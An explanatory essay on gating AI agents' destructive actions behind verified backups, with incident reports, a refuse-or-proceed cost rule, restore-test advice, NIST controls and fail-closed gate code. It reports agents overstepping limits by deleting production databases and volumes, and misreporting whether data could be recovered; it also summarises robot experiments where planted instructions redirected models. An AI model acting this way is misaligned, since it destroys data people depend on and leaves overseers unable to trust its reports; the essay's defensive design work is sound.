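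Crane, citing Railway's documentation, wrote that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, instead writes that the agent's request made the backups "look unavailable" in the customer's dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite, whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that PocketOS has all its data back, but he doesn't specify which copy the data came from. He also writes that Railway has since delayed the deletion of backups, which suggests that the agent's request had at least begun to delete PocketOS's backups.

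Other customers received less encouraging answers. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, someone had deleted the wrong volume on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that this kind of request deletes a volume immediately and permanently. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer was told that Railway could do nothing unless they had made or enabled backups. The customer objected, citing Abdelwahab's post about disaster backups.

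An offsite copy that the customer can't inspect or restore is an unknown backup, even if it turns out to exist. Such a copy, or something like it, rescued PocketOS, but no gate could have verified it on 24 April.

A simple comparison of the volume identifier in the delete request with the backup's location would have been enough to stop this deletion, because a match means the backup won't survive. The harness should also check whether the agent's credentials can delete the backup, since an agent that found one broad token might make a second request to delete it. The developer who lost 48,218 files in September had the same problem with a local Git history, and TechRadar reports that Reddit users recommended keeping a copy on a remote service such as GitHub.

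In the thorough check, an administrator creates a small disposable volume, backs it up, deletes it and checks whether the backup is still there. The administrator has to use the same interface as the agent. Until the PocketOS incident, Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume's deletion, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately, so an administrator who tested through the dashboard would have been falsely reassured.

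Railway has since given the programming interface the same 48-hour soft delete, which hides data but keeps it recoverable during that time. This would have saved PocketOS a great deal of trouble, because Crane noticed the loss quickly. But the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a company that discovered it on Monday morning would have missed the window by most of a day.

### Restoring to something useful

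A backup can be safely stored and still not contain the data someone needs to restore. *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, another thread on Railway's forum, describes a customer who got an empty volume every time they tried to restore a database. Support staff at first implied that the backups held the data. They later found that the rows had been missing from the database before the oldest backup ran, so every backup was an accurate copy of an empty database. Railway eventually reconstructed the records directly from the deleted data.

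Counting the rows would have revealed this, as would a restore test, which means restoring the backup to a separate place and checking the result. A checksum or the backup program's exit status couldn't have. Brent Ozar's *SQL Server DBA’s Guide to the Gitlab Outage* (2017) tells database administrators that "you're only as good as your last restore."

The restore has to go to a separate place because restoring can also destroy data. Railway warns in its documentation that restoring a volume backup removes any newer backups, and that customers can restore a backup only into the project and environment it came from. Someone who tested an old backup there could lose the recent ones. A dump file is easier to test safely because the shop can load it into any spare server running a compatible version of PostgreSQL.

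Simpler checks can rule out some failures before anyone starts a restore. GitLab's problem was a mismatch between PostgreSQL versions 9.2 and 9.6, which a script can detect by comparing the version numbers. For some dump formats, PostgreSQL can also list the tables in the file without loading them, although a table can appear in the list even if its data are damaged.

The shop should also time the restore, because an action is reversible only if recovery comes soon enough. GitLab needed around 18 hours just to copy its data back, because the test environment ran on slow disks. It had once spent over a week restoring a different type of disk snapshot. The shop could wait a week for its retired orders, but not for the tables it needs to take today's payments. Regular restore drills can show that the method works in general and how long it takes, but not that today's file is complete.

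### An agent's word about recovery

Asking the agent whether the data are recoverable is quicker, but its answer can be wrong. In July 2025, a Replit agent that the software investor Jason Lemkin was using deleted a live database. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He then reported that the rollback had worked.

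The agent wrongly said that the data could not be restored. Before a deletion, this mistake leads only to an unnecessary refusal. After a deletion, it can lead to permanent loss, because a person who believes the agent may give up on data that still exist, or overwrite them. If an agent wrongly says that a backup works, the harm comes before the deletion, because the gate may allow the deletion on that basis.

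The PocketOS agent may have been too optimistic. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. This explanation, which Crane presents as a confession, may be inaccurate, because a language model can write a plausible but false account of its own behaviour. The agent also called the deletion irreversible, but Railway later reversed it.

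Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a better report from an agent. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had asked Claude to update page numbers in some old lecture notes. Claude accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. It then listed what it had deleted, said the files were "not restored" and asked whether he could recover them from Dropbox, an online storage service, which he was able to do. The report was useful because it gave the current state of the files and suggested a place to look for copies, without claiming that recovery would work.

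These cases are too few to show how often agents are wrong about recovery. People make the same mistake, as Railway's support staff did with the empty backups, so a statement from an agent or a person can't replace a check. The harness can use what the agent writes to decide where to look, but it should run the check itself and read the result directly, so that the agent can't misreport it.

### A 40 GB dump that ends at 3 GB

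Suppose the shop has freed space on its backup disk and the agent runs the dump again. The last dump anyone restored successfully was 40 GB. Since then, a colleague has changed the script so that pg_dump passes its output to gzip, a compression program. The new dump finishes without an error and produces a 3 GB file.

The 3 GB file could plausibly be either a complete dump or a truncated one. Order records repeat the same product names, towns and status words, so gzip could compress 40 GB of them about thirteenfold, to 3 GB. Or pg_dump may have lost its connection to the database after 24 GB, which gzip then compressed eightfold to 3 GB. If so, gzip would treat the end of its input as normal, close the file properly and return zero. By default, the shell reports only the exit status of the last program in a pipeline, so it would not report pg_dump's failure.

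The small size is therefore a good reason to look further, but it isn't proof by itself. The table compares four checks, assuming the shop's spare server can decompress 250 MB a second and load 50 MB a second into a database.

| Check | Time | If the dump stopped early | If the dump is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size against the last good backup | Under a second | Suspiciously small | Suspiciously small |
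| gzip's own integrity test | Up to 3 minutes | Passes | Passes |
| Row count for the orders table | About 3 minutes, plus a count of the live table | 12 million of 20 million rows | 20 million of 20 million rows |
| Restore test | About 13 minutes, plus time to rebuild indexes | Rows are missing | Everything matches |

The integrity test is the most misleading of these because it confirms only that gzip wrote a valid compressed file, which can contain half a database.

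Comparing row counts is a clear check that takes little extra time. In this type of dump, pg_dump puts each row of a table on its own line, so a script can decompress the file and count the lines for the orders table. The shop retired this table, so nothing should be adding rows, and the counts from the dump and the live table should match exactly. For a table in use, the script would need a count from the same moment as the dump, and the gate would also have to handle any changes between the dump and the drop.

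Even if the counts match, the values inside the rows could be damaged, or the dump could depend on an add-on that the spare server lacks. The restore test checks for both problems. The shop loads the dump into the spare server, compares a checksum of the restored orders with one of the live orders, and runs the accountants' yearly report. It also has to set psql, which loads this type of dump, to stop at the first error, because by default psql carries on after most errors and can still return zero, the code for success.

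The shop should run the restore test here, because nobody urgently needs to delete the table and the test takes only thirteen minutes plus some time for indexes. An agent that drops tables all day couldn't wait that long each time. The shop could save time by dumping only the orders table, which would load in two minutes if it makes up 6 GB of the 40 GB. But the smaller dump would leave out the accountants' view unless the shop added it by name.

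## Deciding whether to refuse or proceed when the backup fails

Suppose the restore test finds only 12 million of the 20 million orders in the new dump. The shop still has no usable backup, and the agent is waiting to drop the table. Refusing delays a job that is probably safe, but proceeding could lose the orders permanently. The shop can compare the two with a short calculation, which it should do before the agent starts work, since nobody may be watching when a dump fails.

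### The decision rule

The calculation needs four estimates:

- *q* is the chance that the action is a mistake, meaning that the shop will later want the old state back.
- *L* is the loss if the action is a mistake and nobody can recover the data.
- *r* is the chance that someone can recover the data without the backup, for example by rebuilding the orders from payment records.
- *D* is the cost of refusing a correct action, such as the delay and the developer's time.

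If the action runs, the shop loses *L* only if the action is a mistake and recovery fails, so the expected loss is *q*(1 − *r*)*L*. If the gate refuses, the shop pays *D* only if the action was correct, so the expected cost is (1 − *q*)*D*. The gate should therefore refuse when

*q*(1 − *r*)*L* > (1 − *q*)*D*

Rearranging this gives a threshold for *q*. The gate should refuse when *q* is above *D* / (*D* + (1 − *r*)*L*).

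The table applies the rule to two invented cases. In the first, a shop could lose its orders table. Permanent loss would cost $200,000 in disputed refunds and rebuilt accounts, but there is a 30% chance of recovering the orders some other way. In the second, the agent could delete a file that someone wanted from a scratch directory, where it keeps temporary files. The file can't be recovered, and losing it would cost $200 in repeated work. In both cases, a refusal costs $150, or about two hours of a developer's time.

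| | Orders table | Scratch directory |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | $200,000 | $200 |
| *r* | 0.3 | 0 |
| *D* | $150 | $150 |
| Refuse if *q* is above | 0.11% | 43% |
| Expected cost of proceeding if *q* is 0.5% | $700 | $1 |
| Expected cost of refusing if *q* is 0.5% | $149 | $149 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 400. If the shop fails closed everywhere, it spends $149 on the scratch directory to avoid an expected loss of $1. If it fails open everywhere, it accepts an expected loss of $700 on the orders table to save $149. No single setting suits both, so each resource needs its own policy. The owner of each table or folder can record whether a failed backup blocks changes to it, and the gate can check that record. A resource with no record should be treated as valuable, for the same reason that an unclassified action is treated as destructive.

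Rough estimates are usually good enough. For the orders table, the answer is the same whether *q* is 0.5% or 5%. When *q* is 0.5%, proceeding makes sense only if refusing would cost more than about $700.

Most teams probably don't know how often their agents propose a mistaken deletion. The nearest measurement is in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed 1,390 simulated customer-service runs by five fairly small models. In 28 of them (2.0%), the agent made at least one change that a formal version of the company's rules forbade. The true rate may be higher, because the replay couldn't check whether customers had consented. But a run can include several changes, and breaking a company rule isn't the same as deleting the wrong thing. The result is still a reason to doubt that agents like these would stay below 0.11%.

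The rule omits the time someone may spend looking into a mistaken action after it is refused, which could be the same two hours. Counting that time raises the scratch directory's threshold to 75% and leaves the orders table's at 0.11%. The rule also omits the work of recovery, such as the Saturday the founder of PocketOS spent helping customers reconstruct their bookings. Adding $5,000 for recovering the orders hardly changes the orders table's threshold. The most serious problem is that the rule uses averages. If a loss would close the shop, *L* should be higher than the loss's face value, because the shop wouldn't survive long enough for its results to average out.

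### A failed backup is evidence about the action

The 0.5% is the chance of a mistake before anyone knows how the dump went. A failed dump should often raise that figure, because the same mistake can spoil both the action and the backup. If the agent has the wrong table name, the dump program may find no such table. If it has connected to the wrong server, its password may not work there.

Suppose backups fail for 20% of mistaken actions but only 2% of correct ones. Over 10,000 destructive actions, the numbers would be:

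| | Mistaken actions | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 9,950 |
| Backup works | 40 | 9,751 |
| Backup fails | 10 | 199 |

Of the 209 actions whose backup fails, 10 are mistakes, a rate of about 4.8%, compared with 0.5% for all actions. If the gate fails open, all 10 run without a backup. If backups failed independently of mistakes, only about one of the 50 mistakes would lack a backup, because the overall backup failure rate is 2.1%. For resources as valuable as the orders table, the 10 mistakes would cost $1.4 million on average, while refusing the 199 correct actions would cost about $30,000.

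This doesn't change the decision for the scratch directory, because 4.8% is still far below 43%. It matters most for resources of middling value. With *D* at $150 and *q* at 0.5%, the gate should let an action run if the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − *r*)*L*, is below about $30,000. At a *q* of 4.8%, that limit falls to about $3,000. When the expected loss is between those two figures, the failed backup changes the right answer from proceeding to refusing.

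How strongly a failed backup suggests that the action is a mistake depends on why the backup failed. GitLab's version mismatch broke every dump of its main database, so a failed dump there was no evidence about any particular action. An error such as "no such table" is stronger evidence. Suppose full disks cause failures for 1.5% of both mistaken and correct actions, and wrong names or passwords cause the rest. A full disk then leaves the chance of a mistake at 0.5%, while a wrong name or password raises it to about 16%. The harness should therefore keep the error message and show it to whoever reviews the refusal. The PocketOS deletion began when the agent hit a credentials error and tried to resolve it. A harness that treated such errors as a warning might have stopped the agent at that point.

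Sometimes a backup fails for a reason that may make the deletion slightly more likely to be correct. For example, a full disk can break a dump, and it is also a common reason to delete old data.

### The value of waiting

The calculation so far assumes that a refusal is final. In practice, if the gate refuses today, the agent can still drop the table tomorrow, but nobody can undo a drop that ran without a backup.

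The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent and nobody yet knows how much people will value the area in future. Even a planner who doesn't mind risk will develop too readily if they simply compare the expected benefits of developing and preserving, because that comparison leaves out the benefit of preserving the area now and deciding again when better information arrives. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value.

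Suppose dropping a smaller table saves the shop $1,000 in storage fees, but there is a 5% chance that the accountants need it and losing it costs $10,000. Dropping it today has an expected gain of $1,000 − $500 = $500, which is better than keeping it forever. The developer could instead ask the accountants and wait a day for their answer, which costs $50. There is a 95% chance that they don't need the table and the shop saves its $1,000, so the expected gain is $950 − $50 = $900, or $400 more than dropping the table today.

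The gain from waiting depends on getting useful information. If nobody asks the accountants, the delay costs $50 and the shop drops the table tomorrow knowing no more than it does today. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of getting an answer is above about 11%. There is also no reason to ask if the developer would drop the table whatever the accountants said.

For the orders table, waiting a day could give the accountants time to answer and an administrator time to clear the backup disk so that a complete dump can be made. The dump may be more useful than the answer, because it makes a mistake recoverable even if the accountants are wrong. But if the refusal goes into a log that nobody reads, neither will happen and *D* will grow every day, so a gate that refuses has to notify someone who can act.

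Arrow and Fisher's argument also assumes that waiting keeps the options open. In some emergencies, waiting is what does the permanent damage.

### A disk about to fill

Suppose the live database has two hours of disk space left, the backup service is down, and the agent proposes to drop the orders table to make room. If the disk fills, the shop can't take new orders until someone fixes it, at a cost of $20,000. That raises *D* from $150 to $20,000 and the threshold to 12.5%. Even a *q* of 4.8% is below that, so the gate should let the drop run, and a rule that always refuses would wrongly block it.

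But the $20,000 figure applies only if nothing else can free enough space in time. The shop might be able to add disk space, delete cached images or move the table to another disk. If an extra $50 of storage solves the problem, refusing the drop costs about $200 including the developer's time, and the threshold falls to 0.14%. The harness should therefore first try the options that preserve data. Dropping the table is justified if they fail and the disk is about to fill, which the harness can measure for itself.

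### An attack in progress

An attacker who has stolen a password may be copying customer records while the backup service is down, perhaps because the attacker broke it. The leak can't be undone, and it gets worse with every minute of waiting. This is a strong argument against making all protective actions wait for a backup.

An ongoing attack is a weaker argument for deleting data than for other emergency measures. A shop under attack can disconnect the server, disable the stolen account or make the database read-only, any of which can stop the attack without removing data. Deleting the attacker's files could also destroy evidence of what was taken. There are exceptions. For example, if a service can delete an access key but can't suspend it, the agent should delete the key, since a new one takes minutes to create.

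*AuthGuard-R* similarly describes pre-authorised emergency actions for robots, each allowed only under narrow conditions. They include returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. The paper also warns against letting the robot run the language model's raw commands whenever the checking software crashes.

The conditions matter because an agent can be wrong about whether there is an emergency. In the paper's experiments, false instructions planted in camera text, audio transcripts and printed notes led the models to depart from their authorised mission in 109 of 240 trials (23 of 120 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 86 of 120 for Qwen2.5 7B). The gate rejected all 109 actions. In an early test, though, it wrongly let a robot return to base because the policy was missing the condition that the battery be low. The gate rejected the same action once that condition was added.

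These experiments covered ordinary missions, not the emergency list, so they don't show how well the list works. The design still suggests a sensible arrangement for the shop, whose list could include disconnecting a server and making the database read-only. The conditions for these actions could depend on measurements rather than on the agent's description of the situation.

### Erasure that a backup would undo

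Some deletions are meant to make data unrecoverable. European data protection law, for example, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. If a customer makes a valid request and the gate requires a fresh backup first, the shop creates a new copy of the data it has to erase. A backup is therefore the wrong precondition for deleting that customer's records.

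The shop can still protect everyone else's data by backing up the database without that customer's rows, so that an administrator can restore the other rows if the command deletes too much. It can also check that the number of rows the command will delete matches the number that belong to the customer. Neither step helps if the agent has the wrong customer, so a person should confirm the identity first. If the backup of the other records fails, the gate can usually block the deletion for a day, because legal deadlines are rarely only minutes away. The shop also has to deal with its older backups, which will contain the customer's data until someone deletes them or they expire.

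### Data that looks worthless

The decision rule already allows for worthless data. Because the scratch directory's threshold is 43%, the agent can normally clear it without a backup. The same is true of caches and build files that a program can recreate. Requiring backups of such data wastes storage and makes people resent the gate.

This exception is weak because the agent may be wrong about what is worthless. The test copy that led to the loss of 48,218 live files had also looked disposable. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the scratch directory contains a link to files worth $200,000. The average loss from a mistake then rises from $200 to about $4,200, and the threshold falls from 43% to 3.5%. A failed backup with a *q* of 4.8% would be enough reason to refuse.

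The owner should mark data as disposable in advance, and the gate should check that the action can't reach anything outside the marked area. An agent's remark that a folder "looks temporary" is too weak to count as a mark.

### Someone who breaks the backup on purpose

A fail-closed rule lets anyone who can break the backup block destructive actions. An attacker who fills the backup disk can stop the shop's agents from deleting or reconfiguring anything valuable, without access to the live data. The attacker could also stop an agent from removing an account the attacker controls. *AuthGuard-R* has a similar weakness, since its security proofs don't cover attacks that flood the network or make the gate unavailable.

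Failing open instead lets the same attacker make every later mistake permanent. Suppose the attacker disables backups for a day in which agents propose 100 deletions, each from a table as valuable as the orders table, and *q* is 0.5%. Failing closed costs the shop about $15,000 in delays. Failing open has an expected cost of $70,000, because the 100 deletions include an average of 0.5 mistakes, at $140,000 per mistake. An attacker who can also influence the agent may get it to propose a harmful deletion, in which case failing open is far worse.

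The objection is still a good reason to limit what a broken backup can block. The gate should deny only actions that need the missing backup, rather than every tool call, as in *Governed MCP*. A second backup store with separate credentials makes the attack harder. If both stores fail, an authorised person can override the denial for an urgent change.

### What refusals cost in practice

The case for refusing depends on *D* being small, and Sankar and colleagues' results give some evidence about whether it is. Their checker, LeanGuard, compares every tool call with a policy written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. If LeanGuard can't determine what a call would do, it blocks the call. A strict backup gate would likewise block a script it couldn't classify.

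In tests on DTap, a benchmark of simulated workplaces that gives agents both ordinary tasks and attacks, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine their effects. Almost half of them, 2,728, were general shell commands. Another 1,143 were financial trades, many of them orders to buy or sell at whatever the market price was. About 40% of the 5,792 calls came from ordinary tasks with no attack.

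The success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, which looks like a terrible price for failing closed. But most of the fall had other causes. The researchers gave the agents permission to read and not to change anything, so any task that required a booking or an email was bound to fail. In the medical simulation, LeanGuard also denied the registration of patients, which most later steps needed. There were 1,918 cases that an agent solved without LeanGuard and failed with it:

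| What LeanGuard first stopped in the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| Patient registration | 992 |
| A change that the agent had no permission or approval to make | 810 |
| A call whose effect it couldn't determine | 67 |
| A call that failed another fail-closed check, such as one for a missing record | 36 |
| Nothing, so the two runs differed by chance | 13 |

Unknown effects were the first obstacle in only 3.5% of the lost cases. That may understate their impact, because an agent that first lacked permission could have run into an unclassifiable call later.

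The number of refused calls is a poor guide to how much refusing reduces task success. Nearly all of the shell commands came up in file-system tasks, yet unknown effects were the first obstacle in only 5 of the 95 file-system cases that agents lost, compared with 60 of 149 in finance. A refusal prevents success when the task requires the refused action, but it makes little difference when the agent has another way to finish or would have failed anyway. In the telecoms simulation, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, the success rate was 75.1% without LeanGuard and 75.3% with it.

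The drop in task completion may also depend on what the gate's refusal messages include. In the customer-service simulations, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard, 68.9% when its messages included only that the call hadn't run, and 70.9% when they also included the broken rule and a hint. The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% is small enough to be chance, but so is the difference between the two kinds of refusal. The more detailed messages more clearly reduced blocked calls, from 983 to 719, because agents made fewer attempts at actions that LeanGuard would deny again.

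A gate might further reduce the disruption from a refusal by suggesting a similar action that it would allow. The researchers looked for such alternatives after the runs and found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. The agents never saw these suggestions, so nobody knows how much they would have helped. A gate could suggest renaming the orders table, which takes it out of use but keeps every row. That may be all the developer needs until the backup works.

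### What NIST requires

American federal agencies and many of their suppliers follow NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Two of its controls deal directly with failure, but neither requires a system to block a deletion when the backup fails.

The first is SC-24, on failing in a known state. Under the text reproduced by Open Security Architecture, the organisation must specify that state, the failures the control covers and the information to preserve. According to the accompanying guidance, preserving information makes it easier to restart the system with less disruption. For the shop, the known state could be an unchanged orders table with the drop denied, and the covered failures could include a dump that stops, hangs or remains unverified. The harness would preserve the proposed tool call, the error message and the partial dump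 so that an administrator could see what had happened and resume the job.

The second control, SI-17, requires the organisation to list the failures it expects, with a procedure for each, and to follow those procedures, according to myctrl.tools' *SI-17 Fail-Safe Procedures*. The guidance includes alerting operators and giving them specific instructions, which may be to restart a system, shut down a process, contact someone or do nothing. "Do nothing" is a risky instruction for a backup gate because it blocks the drop if the harness waits for approval, but lets it run if the harness treats no response as approval. The shop should write "deny the drop" in its procedure instead.

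Its list might begin like this:

| Failure | Procedure |
|---|---|
| No verified backup of the orders table | Deny the drop, allow reads and new dumps, and alert the database administrator |
| No backup of the scratch directory | Allow the deletion if nothing in the directory links outside it, and log the failure |
| No verified backup, and less than two hours of space on the live disk | Add storage, and if that fails, call the administrator on duty to decide on the drop |
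| Main backup store unreachable | Use the second store, and alert the administrator |

An organisation that wrote "email the administrator and drop the table anyway" in the first row would also have listed a failure and a procedure. An auditor might object that this is hardly fail-safe, but the wording of SI-17 doesn't clearly rule it out. SI-17 leaves the choice between refusing and proceeding to the organisation, which is reasonable because the catalogue has to cover both payroll databases and scratch directories.

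Other controls in the catalogue leave similar choices to the organisation. Under SI-7(5), which covers automatic responses to unauthorised changes, NIST lets an organisation set different responses for different types of information, or even for specific pieces of it. A separate backup policy for each resource follows the same principle. SI-6 requires an organisation to check that its chosen security functions work. If a check fails, the organisation must alert someone and then shut the system down, restart it or take another action it has specified. A backup gate falls under SI-6 only if the organisation lists it among the functions to check.

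## Building a gate whose own errors deny the action

The shop's procedure is to deny dropping the orders table unless there is a verified backup. The gate that enforces this is ordinary software, so it will sometimes crash, hang or misread a reply. Its programmer can't write a rule for every fault, but can arrange the code so that the drop runs only after every earlier step has succeeded.

### The algorithm

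This pseudocode handles any call that changes data. Calls that only read can skip it if they use a database account that can't write.

```
handle(call):
    try, for at most 60 minutes:
        kind, target = classify(call)
        require kind == "backup can cover"
        lock(target)
        backup = copy(target)
        require verify(backup, target) == "verified"
        approval = approve(call, target, backup, valid for 60 seconds)
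        require log(approval) == "written"
    if anything above failed or ran out of time:
        unlock(target), log the reason, tell a person
        return "denied"
```

    result = execute(call, approval)   # the only line that changes the shop's data
    unlock(target), log(result), keep(backup) for 30 days
    return result
```

Each `require` line abandons the attempt unless the comparison is true. If the dump hangs, the time limit ends the attempt. The gate denies the drop if the checking program returns anything other than "verified", such as "failed", "unknown", an empty reply or a web server's error page. A gate that tested `verify(...) != "failed"` instead would accept the error page. The two tests correspond to Saltzer and Schroeder's distinction between granting permission and listing exclusions.

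The log record comes before the drop because an administrator may later need it to find the right backup. If the log's disk is full, the gate denies the drop.

A crash is harmless as long as nothing else can run the drop. If the gate's process dies while verifying the dump, the table is not dropped. After a restart, the gate has to begin again from `classify`, because the data and the backup may have changed.

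An error during `execute` is different because a result of "denied" could be false. If the database connection breaks at that moment, the table may or may not still exist. The gate should record the outcome as unknown, keep the backup and check whether the table is still there.

The gate also has to run before the tool does. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes denials that prevent an action from denials that let the action run and withhold its result. A check that runs only on results can stop an agent from reading a password that a tool has fetched, but it can't prevent the loss of the orders table.

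The same paper recommends a separate "unevaluated" label for actions where the checker produced no verdict, because counting them as either compliant or violating distorts the statistics. The shop's gate should deny these actions too, but log them separately. If 30 of a month's 40 denials were gate timeouts, the administrator needs to repair the gate, but might investigate the backups instead if the log recorded all 40 as bad backups.

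### The interval between the backup and the action

A backup preserves the data at one moment, and the action happens later. Suppose the agent has to replace the shop's table of current orders, which gains four rows a minute. pg_dump saves the table as it stood when the dump began. If the dump takes 10 minutes and the checks take another 15, 100 orders arrive before the agent drops the old table. Restoring the dump would work without errors but wouldn't recover those orders.

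To close this interval in PostgreSQL, the gate can open a transaction and lock the table in "share" mode, which lets other programs read it but not write to it. pg_dump only reads, so it can still make the dump. The gate then drops the table in the same transaction. This also fails closed, because if the gate's connection breaks before the drop, the database cancels the transaction and releases the lock, so the drop can't run without the lock.

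A 25-minute lock on the retired orders table inconveniences nobody, but on the current orders table it would stop customers from buying anything. The gate can instead make and test the dump without a lock, then lock the table briefly and compare it with the dump. If anything has changed, the gate can back up the new rows before going on, or deny the drop. For a live table, the comparison needs a checksum of the contents or a counter that goes up with every change, because a row count would miss a changed delivery address. The gate also has to hold the lock from the comparison until the drop, or an order could arrive between the two.

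Files are harder to lock, since on many systems a program can ignore another program's lock. A gate can instead list each file in the backup with its size and checksum, and delete only listed files that still match. A file that arrives after the backup isn't on the list, so it survives. The final command to remove the folder then fails because the folder isn't empty, which is a useful warning. The gate should delete each file right after checking it, since another program could change the file in between.

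The command can also change during the interval. OpenParallax's *Action Validation* describes how an open-source agent system guards against this. When the agent proposes a call, the system computes a SHA-256 hash, a checksum that is practically impossible to forge, from the tool's name and arguments. It computes the hash again just before execution and blocks the call if the two differ.

A hash of the command catches a changed command but not a changed target. `make clean` has the same hash whether its recipe deletes build files or source code. The approval should also identify what the command will affect. For a PostgreSQL table, the gate can record the internal number the database assigns, which will no longer match if someone replaces the table with a new one of the same name. It can also record a folder's real location after following any links, and a script's checksum.

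The approval needs an expiry time because the evidence behind it goes out of date. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) tests this with 18 cases in six groups, where the cases in each group begin with identical data. The system must let the agent continue in one case, where the original conditions still hold, and withhold permission in another, where the evidence for the recovery point has expired. A system would therefore fail the test if it always refused or never rechecked its evidence.

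The gate should also accept each approval only once. *Shield*, the part of OpenParallax that checks proposed calls, gives its verdicts an expiry time so that the system can cache them. Caching is reasonable for a verdict on whether a command looks malicious, but it is unsafe for an approval that depends on a backup. An agent might drop a table, create and fill a new one with the same name, and send the identical drop command a few seconds later. The cached approval would then refer to a backup that contains only the old rows.

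### Write-ahead logging

Write-ahead logging in databases is a close precedent for the rule that the copy must be safe before the change begins. A database keeps recently used data in memory and writes changes to disk when convenient, which can be before a transaction has finished.

Suppose a customer is buying a lamp, and the database reduces the stock from 12 to 11. It writes 11 to the disk, but the power fails before the purchase is complete. When the database restarts, it has to restore the 12, so a record of the old value must already be on the disk. Write-ahead logging guarantees this by requiring the log record to reach the disk before the changed data does. If the data got there first, the disk would briefly hold 11 with no record of 12.

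The gate uses the same order, with the dump in place of the log record and the drop in place of the new stock figure, so the dump must be durable before the drop runs. PostgreSQL handles undo differently. It leaves old versions of rows in the table for a while and uses its log mainly to repeat changes that a crash interrupted.

The gate has to keep the backup long after the drop has succeeded. A mistaken deletion usually commits (becomes final) without trouble, and the shop discovers the mistake later, perhaps when the accountants run their yearly report. Databases are a poor guide to how long the backup should last, because a database only has to be able to undo a transaction until it commits, and can then discard the old values.

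### Policies that nobody chose

Many backup scripts fail open because of a detail of the programming language, without anyone having decided that they should. In these shell commands, `dump.sh` writes a backup and `drop.sh` deletes the table:

```
./dump.sh ; ./drop.sh                         # drops the table after any failure
./dump.sh && ./drop.sh                        # drops it only if the dump returned zero
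./dump.sh | gzip > new.gz && ./drop.sh        # drops it if gzip returned zero
./dump.sh || echo "dump failed" ; ./drop.sh   # prints a message, then drops it
```

The shell runs the command after a semicolon even if the one before it failed. A new line works the same way, so a plain script with the dump on one line and the drop on the next fails open. `&&` runs the drop only if the command before it succeeds, but when the dump is piped into gzip, the shell checks gzip's exit status instead of the dump's, as with the shop's 3 GB file. With `set -o pipefail`, the whole pipeline fails if any program in it fails.

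The version that prints "dump failed" still drops the table, even though it looks the most careful. Programmers often add `set -e` to stop a script at the first failed command, but that doesn't help here because the shell ignores a failure when `||` follows the command.

When a dump command redirects its output with `>`, the shell empties the output file before the dump program starts. If the shop writes every dump to the same file name, yesterday's good dump is lost even if the new one fails immediately. Each dump should go to a new file name, and the old dump should stay until a check has verified the new one.

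Exceptions can also reverse a policy. In Python, a function that fails usually raises an exception, which stops the program unless some other code catches it:

```
try:
    make_backup("orders")
except Exception as error:
    log(error)
drop_table("orders")
```

Without the `try` and `except` lines, a failed backup would end the program before the drop. Someone probably added them to make the program sturdier, but they make it fail open. Reddy and colleagues' harness deliberately fails open when its gates hit errors, but a backup script more often does so by accident. Moving the drop inside the `try` block, directly after the backup, fixes this example.

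Python's usual function for running another program, `subprocess.run`, doesn't raise an exception when pg_dump returns an error unless the programmer adds `check=True`. It also waits forever by default, so if pg_dump hangs, the table stays safe but nobody is alerted.

An agent can write any of these lines itself. If it sends the dump and the drop as a single shell command, the gate cannot check the dump before the drop runs. The gate should deny the combined command and ask the agent to send the drop separately. When the agent does, the gate makes its own backup before the drop runs.

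### A sandbox that discards its snapshots

Published designs can leave the same gap. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, treats every command from a coding agent as a transaction that either succeeds or leaves the files unchanged. The algorithm has five steps:

1. A policy engine classifies the command as safe, unsafe or uncertain.
2. A safe command, such as `git status`, runs immediately. An unsafe one, such as `rm -rf /`, returns an error.
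3. For an uncertain command, which is one that may change files, the sandbox copies the working folder and then runs the command.
4. If the command returns an error, the sandbox restores the folder from the copy.
5. If the command returns zero, the sandbox discards the copy and gives the agent the output.

The algorithm doesn't specify what to do when a copy fails. The Python prototype uses the standard `shutil` library, which normally raises an exception when it can't copy a file. A simple implementation might therefore stop before running the command, while one that caught and logged the exception would carry on. If the sandbox carried on with an incomplete copy and the command then failed, step 4 could replace a complete folder with an incomplete one.

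CAPER also depends on its snapshots working, but its approver judges a command's effects. Yan's sandbox relies on the exit status, which doesn't reliably show whether a change was wanted. If an agent deletes the wrong folder with a valid command, the command returns zero and the sandbox discards the only remaining copy. The script that deleted 48,218 live files would also have counted as a success if it ended normally. Conversely, a command that edits a file and then runs a failing test returns an error, so the sandbox would undo an edit that the developer may have wanted to keep.

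Yan tested the sandbox 20 times in each of four categories and reports that it ran all the read-only commands, blocked all the destructive ones on its list, rolled back all the failures and kept all the valid changes. Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level. More importantly, none of the categories covers either weakness, a failed snapshot or an unwanted deletion that returns zero.

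The sandbox also adds more delay than Yan reports. Installing a Python package took 4.69 seconds without it and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but the extra 1.82 seconds is 39% of 4.69. Most of the extra time was spent copying a 250 MB project. At the same speed, copying the shop's 40 GB database would take about five minutes.

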